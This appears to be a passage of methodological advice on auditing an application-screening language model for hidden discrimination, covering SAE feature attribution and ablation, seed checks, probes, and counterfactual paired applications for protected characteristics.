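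The published SAEs are the best option for finding factors that nobody has thought of. ConceptShap could use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as labels, but 2,000 applications is far fewer than the 12,000 texts in the benchmark's smallest dataset. ConceptShap could also reach high completeness while missing a concept that matters in only 1% of applications, and an auditor may care about that concept.

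The auditor can apply SAEs from two of the later layers to the hidden state just before the answer. On half the applications, they would rank the features by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the log-odds, which estimates how much the feature contributes to "yes". They would then ablate the top 50 features on the other half. Using separate applications matters because, with tens of thousands of features, some will be associated with refusals by chance.

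The auditor can use the extra seeds in *Gemma Scope 2* to check whether a feature recurs, but only at the SAE size and sparsity for which those seeds exist. PCA and random directions give a baseline for the change in log-odds. If a feature seems to stand for "recent immigrant", a probe trained on labelled applications can show whether the feature misses some recent immigrants' applications. The auditor should then rewrite real applications to add or remove the relevant details and run the unmodified model on the rewritten versions.

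If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the hidden state just before "yes" may mostly reflect a conclusion the model has already written. The auditor would then need to examine the tokens where the reasoning first turns towards approval or refusal, and regenerate the rest of the answer after each ablation.

Even if the auditor finds no suspicious features, the model could still discriminate, because an SAE can miss a concept or spread it over several features, each with a small effect. The auditor should therefore run the paired applications for age, sex, nationality and any other legally protected characteristic, whatever the SAE shows.
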